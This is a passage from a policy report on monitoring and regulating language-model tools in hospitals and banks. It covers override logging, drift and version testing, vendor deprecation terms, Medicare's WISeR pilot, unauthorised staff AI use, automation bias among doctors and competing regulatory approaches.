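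The hospital should also store its test letters and marks on its own systems. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that its Evals service, including the graders, would close on 30 November, and pointed customers to another product.

### Overrides and incidents

The specialists' corrections give the hospital some information about every letter with almost no extra work. The software can store the proposed level, the final level and the time between them. Nonalgorithmic recommends recording how long each review took and which outputs clinicians reversed. A specialist who accepts 40 proposals in ten minutes has spent about 15 seconds on each and probably hasn't read the letters.

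An override doesn't show whether the specialist or the tool was right. Patil and colleagues warn that a clinician and a model together can perform worse than the model alone, so some corrections may introduce errors. The hospital could learn more by hiding the tool's proposal on 20 random letters a week until the specialist has chosen a level. If specialists disagree with the tool on 15% of these letters but change only 5% of the proposals they can see, the proposals are influencing them. A second specialist could decide which level was right in each disagreement. After a year, the hospital would have 1,040 letters with initially hidden proposals, almost enough for one period in the calculation above.

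To find incidents worth reporting, the hospital can search its records for signs that a patient waited too long, such as a second letter from the same family doctor within six weeks, or an emergency admission of a patient who is still on the waiting list. If staff find either, they should reread the original letter and look up which configuration of the tool rated it. The search will miss patients who went elsewhere, but it doesn't rely on a doctor suspecting the software.

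If the fault is in the model, it may affect other hospitals too, so the group should also report it to the model developer, after removing patients' details.

### Changes in the letters and in the model

Staff can detect some forms of drift without medical review. If the tool rates 160 of 800 letters urgent in one month and only 120 of 800 in the next, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Staff should also track how many letters exceed the maximum input length, since the model never receives the end of those letters.

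A fall in urgent ratings may have a harmless cause, such as a new clinic nearby that takes urgent patients. Staff can check by rerunning the 50 letters saved in the hospital's record, and should run each one several times to allow for normal variation. If the levels have changed, the cause is in the model, the prompt or the criteria. If they are the same, the incoming letters have probably changed.

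Hosted models can change a great deal between versions. Researchers from Stanford and Berkeley asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved on the same task. Those models are long out of date and hospitals have no need to identify primes, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a newer version is better at everything.

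Testing a new version takes less work than detecting drift, because both versions can process the same letters. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 letters with agreed levels. The old version makes 20 serious errors and the new one makes 40, with ten in common, so the new version has corrected ten errors and added 30. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about twice in 1,000 tests. The doctors set the agreed levels once, so only the summaries need fresh review. The hospital should set the pass mark before it sees the results, as in a device maker's change control plan.

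### What suppliers promise about versions

This test requires the old version to remain available until the new one has passed. The table compares the terms that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish with those in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Supplier | Published terms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants; possibly two weeks for previews | GPT-4.1: notice on 14 October 2026, shutdown on 14 January 2027 |
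| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 |
| Google | A retirement date for each version, sometimes only a "not before" date | Gemini 2.5 Pro: released on 17 June 2025, retirement not before 16 October 2026 |
| Microsoft, for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud | At least 12 months' availability, plus six months for existing customers | A new customer can't start using a version after its first 12 months |

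OpenAI allows itself to retire models with less notice for safety or compliance reasons. Its list shows only three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with no reason given for the period being under six months. Anthropic has shortened its terms. In an earlier version of its *Model Deprecations* page, it promised at least six months' notice and a year of guaranteed availability. Claude Opus 3 got six months' notice in 2025, while Claude Opus 4 got two in 2026. A hospital that approved a tool under the old terms would have had to plan again, unless its contract fixed the notice period.

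If a full test takes three weeks, 60 days is enough to test one tool. But if twenty tools depend on the same model, a single team could finish only two of them in that time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 60 days also include Christmas and New Year.

Developers leave the testing to their customers. OpenAI recommends running representative requests on both the old and new models before switching, and Anthropic advises testing well before the old model's retirement date.

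The hospital also has to check what a model's name refers to. Google has offered an "auto-updated alias", a name that always refers to its latest stable version, so a tool that used it could switch to a new version without any action by the hospital. Anthropic's undated name for Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, refers to the same model as the dated one. Even a fixed version does not preserve every setting. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the API version it released on 21 October 2026, and a request that includes it now returns an error. If the hospital's record lists "temperature 0", its IT staff may have to rewrite the request and repeat the test.

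A replacement model must also be available to the hospital. In September 2026, for example, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to customers that had already used them, although it promised to keep serving those customers until further notice.

A hospital that buys a finished tool relies on the vendor to pass on any notice that the underlying model will be retired. For example, in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make, which sells software for automating office work, told customers that processes using two Claude models would fail after that date unless they chose a replacement. Retirement dates can also differ between cloud platforms, because Amazon and Google set their own for the Claude models they host. Anthropic tells customers on cloud platforms to check the dates and not to wait for an email.

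The hospital can get logs more easily for a tool it runs itself, because every letter and answer passes through the hospital's own software. Anthropic also lets customers export their usage by model, which would help the group find a forgotten tool that still uses a version being retired. If a vendor runs the tool, the hospital needs a contractual right to the logs to investigate errors on its own.

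### What Medicare found by checking WISeR

WISeR, the Medicare pilot on approving treatments in advance, is a rare case in which the monitoring of a working AI system became public. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, hired six companies to review requests in six states from January 2026. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) sued for the agency's records and published about 1,000 pages in September. Another 800 pages followed on 27 October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*).

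The October records confirm that the agency challenged four of the six vendors. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes the letters:

- Genzeon, New Jersey, 6 February: 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit for a first decision was three.
- Innovaccer, Ohio, 20 February: its online portal was still not working after an extended deadline. The agency demanded a plan to correct this and threatened to withhold payment.
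- Zyter, Arizona, 27 February: the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients.
- Virtix Health, Washington, 17 March: some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and there were "denial patterns that raise questions".

Most of these problems concern paperwork. Medicare could detect a late letter by comparing two dates, without judging whether the patient needed the treatment. Only the Virtix letter included doubts about the decisions themselves. EFF had also asked for any tests of the vendors' software for accuracy, bias and invented content. After the September release, it still considered important questions about the AI unanswered. The hospital group could copy these paperwork checks immediately by counting letters that got no proposal, proposals that arrived late and summaries that came back empty.

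The Washington Post reported the Texas approval rates, 62% at first and 84% after human review, months before EFF released anything, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* adds that the newspaper's research service had interviewed the chief medical officer of Cohere Health, the Texas vendor. The figures are therefore credible press reports from an early stage in one state. Nonalgorithmic cites them beside EFF's records, but the released records don't confirm them.

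The figures also don't measure the AI's error rate. A clinician must sign off every denial, so software that approves the clear cases and sends the rest for review may be working as designed. Some requests probably lacked documents, since Cohere's chief medical officer expected approvals to rise as doctors learned what to submit. The figures don't measure wrong approvals either. Texas Medicine Today's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* quotes the company as saying that it approves most online requests in real time, and the reported review covered only the others. The referral tool's override log would miss errors in ordinary-looking proposals if specialists looked closely only at those that seemed odd, so reviewers should sample accepted proposals too.

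An approval rate can also change while the software stays the same. Innovaccer told Medicare before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, so a high approval rate in Ohio's first weeks would not be evidence of good AI. From July, Medicare planned to exempt doctors whose requests are approved at least 90% of the time. Removing their requests from the figures should lower the overall rate, even if the software treats the remaining requests as before.

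A table of reversals would also count each one as a corrected decision without showing the harm done while the patient waited. Senator Cantwell's office describes a man whose back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. WISeR denied his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first application.

*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett, researchers outside WISeR, who measured the programme's overall effect by comparing the six states with others over the first six months. Use of spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and use of the other targeted treatments by about 20%, while treatments outside the programme showed no significant change. The comparison makes it likely that WISeR caused the fall, but it can't separate wasteful treatments from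 necessary ones, which would take a review of individual patients.

Medicare had more power over its vendors than most hospitals have over theirs, because it could withhold their pay. But it had also given them a reason to deny requests, since they earn a share of the savings. According to EFF, poor quality scores reduce that pay by only 5% to 10%. A vendor that increased its savings by 20% through wrongful denials and received the full 10% penalty would still earn 8% more, unless enough patients appealed and won.

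## What rules tied to a stated purpose cannot reach

Medicare could check WISeR's vendors because it had hired them for one job. A general-purpose model has no single job, which leads to the strongest argument against adapting sector rules to such models:

- Sector rules apply to a tool because of its stated purpose.
- A general-purpose model has no stated purpose.
- A sector rule therefore either never applies to the model or applies to all its uses at once.

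If the argument is right, the hospital group is subject either to no rule or to one it cannot meet, because nobody can test a model for every task.

### Testing the argument

Whether device law applies depends on a stated purpose, but several other rules depend on what the deployer does. The duties to give reasons for refusing credit and to avoid discrimination in patient care apply as soon as someone uses a general-purpose model for credit decisions or patient care.

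But a rule can assume a purpose without mentioning one. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain that a test of a single-task tool has a clear target, a limited range of inputs and reproducible results, and that a test without a task has none of these. They criticise a New Mexico bill, HB 60, that defined AI broadly enough to include chatbots but required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output, which can be listed for a credit score but not for a chatbot's answer.

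A general-purpose language model has no particular purpose in training, where developers teach it to predict missing words rather than to do a task such as sorting referrals. Once someone uses the model, its purpose depends on how they describe the use. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that the same system looks general if its use is described as "social media" and much narrower if it is described as "translation". The hospital group could likewise write "administrative support" or "proposes urgency levels for adult referrals to two clinics". The deployer, unlike the model developer, can write the second description, which is specific enough to test.

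A narrow description is useful only if people stay within it. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, imagine a tool that helps family doctors detect lung cancer on X-rays. One doctor asks it for a report on suspected cancer. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and it answers, although its maker intended it only for cancer. They conclude that a prompt can introduce a new intended use. They propose that the maker work backward, first identifying the likely users, their questions and the resulting hazards, and then deciding what the tool is for.

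The referral tool largely avoids this problem because specialists can't type questions into it. A chat window is harder to confine. Freyer and colleagues relay a proposal for technical limits that would keep the output of medical products built on language models within a defined purpose. In Weissman's tests, written instructions alone failed to keep output within such a purpose.

The remaining claim is that a rule tied to a stated purpose must apply to nothing or to everything. Both outcomes are possible. In the United States, a chatbot can stay outside medical device law if its developer disclaims medical use. In the EU, the opposite may happen. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify a system that its provider presents as broadly useful as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses.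 Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. Even if adopted, the guidelines would not be binding.

In an intermediate case, the rule applies only to one use and to the organisation that chose it. For example, an employer that ranks applicants with a chatbot takes on a provider's duties. The argument that these rules cannot apply without a stated purpose therefore fails for the referral tool and the bank's memo tool. It holds for the general questions that staff type into a chat window, because nobody can predict them.

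### Uses that nobody registered

Staff put many of those questions to tools their employer did not choose. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells AI tools for health care, surveyed 518 health professionals in December 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, 17% had used a tool their organisation had not authorised, and another 40% had come across one. One in ten had used such a tool for direct patient care. The most common reason for using unauthorised tools was speed.

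Doctors who use generative AI at work are often not breaking any ban. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* reports on a January 2025 survey of 1,005 British family doctors, a quarter of whom used generative AI in their clinical work. Only 3% said their employer had prohibited it, and 95% had received no professional training in it. Of those who used it, 27% asked it to suggest possible diagnoses and 24% used it for referrals. A hospital's referral tool may therefore receive letters that another language model helped to write, and the hospital's test letters may not represent these.

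Finance firms have more rules, but their staff don't always follow them. LexisNexis reports that 53% of finance professionals use generative AI without formal approval, although nearly eight in ten firms have a policy on it. *UK finance staff use generative AI daily, survey finds* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a survey of 2,000 people in British finance and insurance, in which 61% used generative AI every day and many doubted that their employer could fully monitor the risks. Smarsh, which published that survey, sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in the finding. The percentages in all these surveys are uncertain, but even if the true rates were half those reported, a bank's model inventory would be badly incomplete.

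Disclosure and notification rules can still apply, as a case in Pennsylvania shows. On 5 May 2026, Community Bank discovered that someone had used an unauthorised AI application to process customers' data, including names, social security numbers and dates of birth. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) presumes that it was an employee trying to save time. The bank's parent company judged the incident serious enough to report to investors, and Wilson Sonsini calls the company's filing the first of its kind to result from unauthorised AI use rather than an outside attack. The bank also had to notify customers and regulators.

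Those duties applied because customer data had left the bank's control, regardless of what the AI was used for. They would not have applied if the employee had removed the names and asked the same application whether a borrower looked creditworthy. The customer data would then have stayed safe, but an untested model would have influenced a loan without the bank's knowledge.

Employers can reduce this kind of use. Wilson Sonsini suggests software that blocks sensitive data from reaching unapproved services, limits on consumer chatbots and a list of approved tools. None of these would stop a doctor who describes a case to a chatbot on her own phone. Offering staff a good approved assistant would probably help more, since many of them are looking for speed. The employer could also review a sample of staff conversations with it. If a hospital finds that 30 doctors a week ask about antibiotic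 doses, it needs to test or forbid that use. But staff who know that someone reads their questions may go back to their phones, so the hospital should tell them it is looking for common uses, not for people to discipline.

### When the reviewer defers to the system

Many of the rules, including the FDA's exemption and California's law on patient messages, rely on a person who can check the output. The EU draft gives human review less weight. As Arthur Cox explains, involving a person does not remove a system's high-risk status, because it does not change what the system is for.

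*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested how well doctors catch errors. In the summer of 2025, researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got the original recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

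The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. Because only half the cases contained errors, the drop in those cases may have been about twice as large. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

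The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. An error rate of 50% is also far higher than a hospital should accept. But rarer errors could be harder to catch, because a specialist who has seen 200 good proposals has less reason to question the next one.

Showing the sources doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone and then saw a language model's answer with cited sources. They judged whether the sources supported the model's answer and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

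Doctors who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the model's wrong answer, but in only eight of 23 when one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues stress that the doctors did not defer blindly. Still, citing a source is the most promising way for a language model to meet the FDA's fourth criterion, and in this study a misleading source made doctors much less likely to resist bad advice.

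Human review may also add less accuracy than lawmakers expect. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors working with AI beat doctors using ordinary resources but did not clearly beat the AI alone. A person can still do things the model can't, such as phone the patient, and someone has to be accountable for the decision.

A rule could require evidence that the review works, not just that it takes place. For example, the hospital group could slip ten invented letters with obviously wrong urgency levels into the specialists' queue every month and count how many they correct. Airport security tests its staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. If the specialists caught only four of the ten, the hospital group could not treat their approval as a safeguard.

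### Agents that take many steps

The referral tool makes one proposal per letter. An agent could also open the patient's record, order a blood test, choose a clinic, book the appointment and write to the patient. If it takes 20 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of error, about 18% of its runs will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰).

Errors may build on one another. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that an agent's mistaken judgement can become embedded in a chain of execution, evaluation and re-planning. For example, an agent might mistake last year's blood test for a new one, write in the patient's record that her inflammation has settled, and then book a routine appointment. A specialist who checks the booking against the record will find that they agree, because both rest on the same mistake.

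Asking a person to approve every step is not realistic. Handling 10,000 letters a year, with 20 steps each, would require 200,000 approvals, which would take 833 hours at 15 seconds each. Doctors would need less time, 667 hours, to check all of the current tool's outputs in full. Fifteen seconds is also too short to notice that a blood test is a year old.

The hospital could require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse and have ordinary software check the dates. It could also bar the agent from writing in the record. These measures would control the worst consequences, but a specialist who approves only the booking still wouldn't see how the agent reached it.

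Enzai's commentary on the draft guidelines holds that a chain of agents working toward a high-risk decision counts as one system. On that reading, splitting the work among several agents would not avoid the EU's rules. This settles which rules apply, but not where in the chain a hospital should put a person.

### One flaw in thousands of places

Each hospital and bank monitors its own tools, but many of these tools rely on the same few models. Wang and colleagues describe how companies that build on general-purpose AI increasingly depend on a small number of providers. A flaw in one model can therefore cause a correlated failure, in which many organisations make the same mistake at the same time.

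In a hypothetical case, 300 hospitals use referral tools built on one model, and each receives 2,000 urgent letters a year. An update raises the rate of serious errors on those letters from 2% to 2.5%. Each hospital has ten more errors a year, fewer than one a month, but 3,000 more patients are affected across all 300.

A single hospital would probably not notice this smaller rise. Detecting a doubling from 2% to 4% requires 1,137 checked outputs, but by the same formula this rise requires about 13,800, both before and after the update. One hospital would take almost seven years to produce that many urgent letters. If all 300 hospitals pooled their results, each would have to check only 46 letters before the update and 46 after. They would need to mark errors in the same way, and differences in their prompts would complicate the comparison, but they would have the evidence within weeks.

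No sector regulator has the job of collecting evidence across sectors about a flaw in a general-purpose model. A model that overlooks facts near the end of long documents, for example, could lead banks to miss lawsuits and employers to miss qualifications. A bank examiner would see one part of the problem and a hospital another. Similarly, a job applicant whom one model ranks too low may be rejected by every employer that uses it. New York's bias audits would not reveal this, since they report selection rates for groups and do not track individual applicants across employers.

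An advantage of a shared model is that the developer can correct a fault for every customer at once. Wang and colleagues show why organisations depend on a few providers but do not measure how often their tools fail together, so the size of the risk is unknown.

Serious crime is an even worse fit for rules on deployers, because the criminal is the deployer. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon won't follow rules to register the purpose or check the output for fairness. Wang and colleagues generally oppose rules aimed at the model but accept them here as a last resort, under three conditions: rules on uses must be impractical; the harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits must outweigh the drawbacks. They also recommend measures outside the model. A person with a dangerous design still needs biological materials and a laboratory, so governments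 can screen who buys the materials.

### Who should make the rules

One camp wants existing regulators to oversee AI using shared standards. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely instead on "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise" and industry-led standards. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* supports this approach.

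The best reason to leave rules to sector regulators is that harm depends on the use. A regulator that knows medicine can tell that missing a patient's loss of vision matters more than writing a clumsy summary. Wang and colleagues add that the uses of a general-purpose model have little in common except technical features such as its size, so rules for the model tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". But sector regulators have uneven powers. ONC could impose rules on records vendors but not on their competitors, and hospitals have no equivalent of the bank examiner.

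Others prefer one law for important decisions in every sector. The EU chose this approach for high-risk systems, as Colorado did in its 2024 law, and the proposed federal AI Civil Rights Act would prohibit discriminatory algorithms across sectors. The argument is strong for decisions about people. A tenant whom an algorithm rejects has much the same interest in a fair decision and an explanation as a borrower, but no examiner supervises her landlord. Wang and colleagues agree that tools for hiring, lending and tenant screening share enough risks for common rules, but they doubt that the same approach can cover a model that also writes children's stories and computer code. A general law also has to list the decisions it covers, and the EU's list leaves out loans to companies.

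The third position puts duties on model developers and leaves sector rules in place for everyone else. Its main American example is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It provides for public reports on each new frontier model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, incident reports, and licensed independent verifiers, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. Capitol Releases reports that the advocacy group Public Knowledge endorsed the bill.

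The bill grew out of a June draft that left most deployers outside its direct scope, as PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted. ArcaMax adds that for three years the draft would have overridden state laws on developing models, but not state laws on using them. So a hospital or bank would have kept its existing duties.

The best reason for this approach is that only the developer can correct the model for everyone. The developer's duties also apply when a doctor uses a chatbot that her hospital doesn't know about. But lawmakers may require tests that nobody knows how to run. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this objection to a similar federal blueprint published by OpenAI, arguing that the blueprint's most important requirements, including audits and evaluations of severe risks,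 rely on methods that do not yet exist.

Of the three, combining developer duties with sector rules would address the most problems, because the hospital can test its own use and the developer can deal with faults that all its customers share. The FRONTIER Act would provide only part of this. Like California's SB 53, it requires incident reports only for severe risks, so the 3,000 extra errors in the example would probably go unreported. A duty to warn customers about ordinary faults would help those hospitals more, and would not depend on new methods for measuring catastrophic risk.
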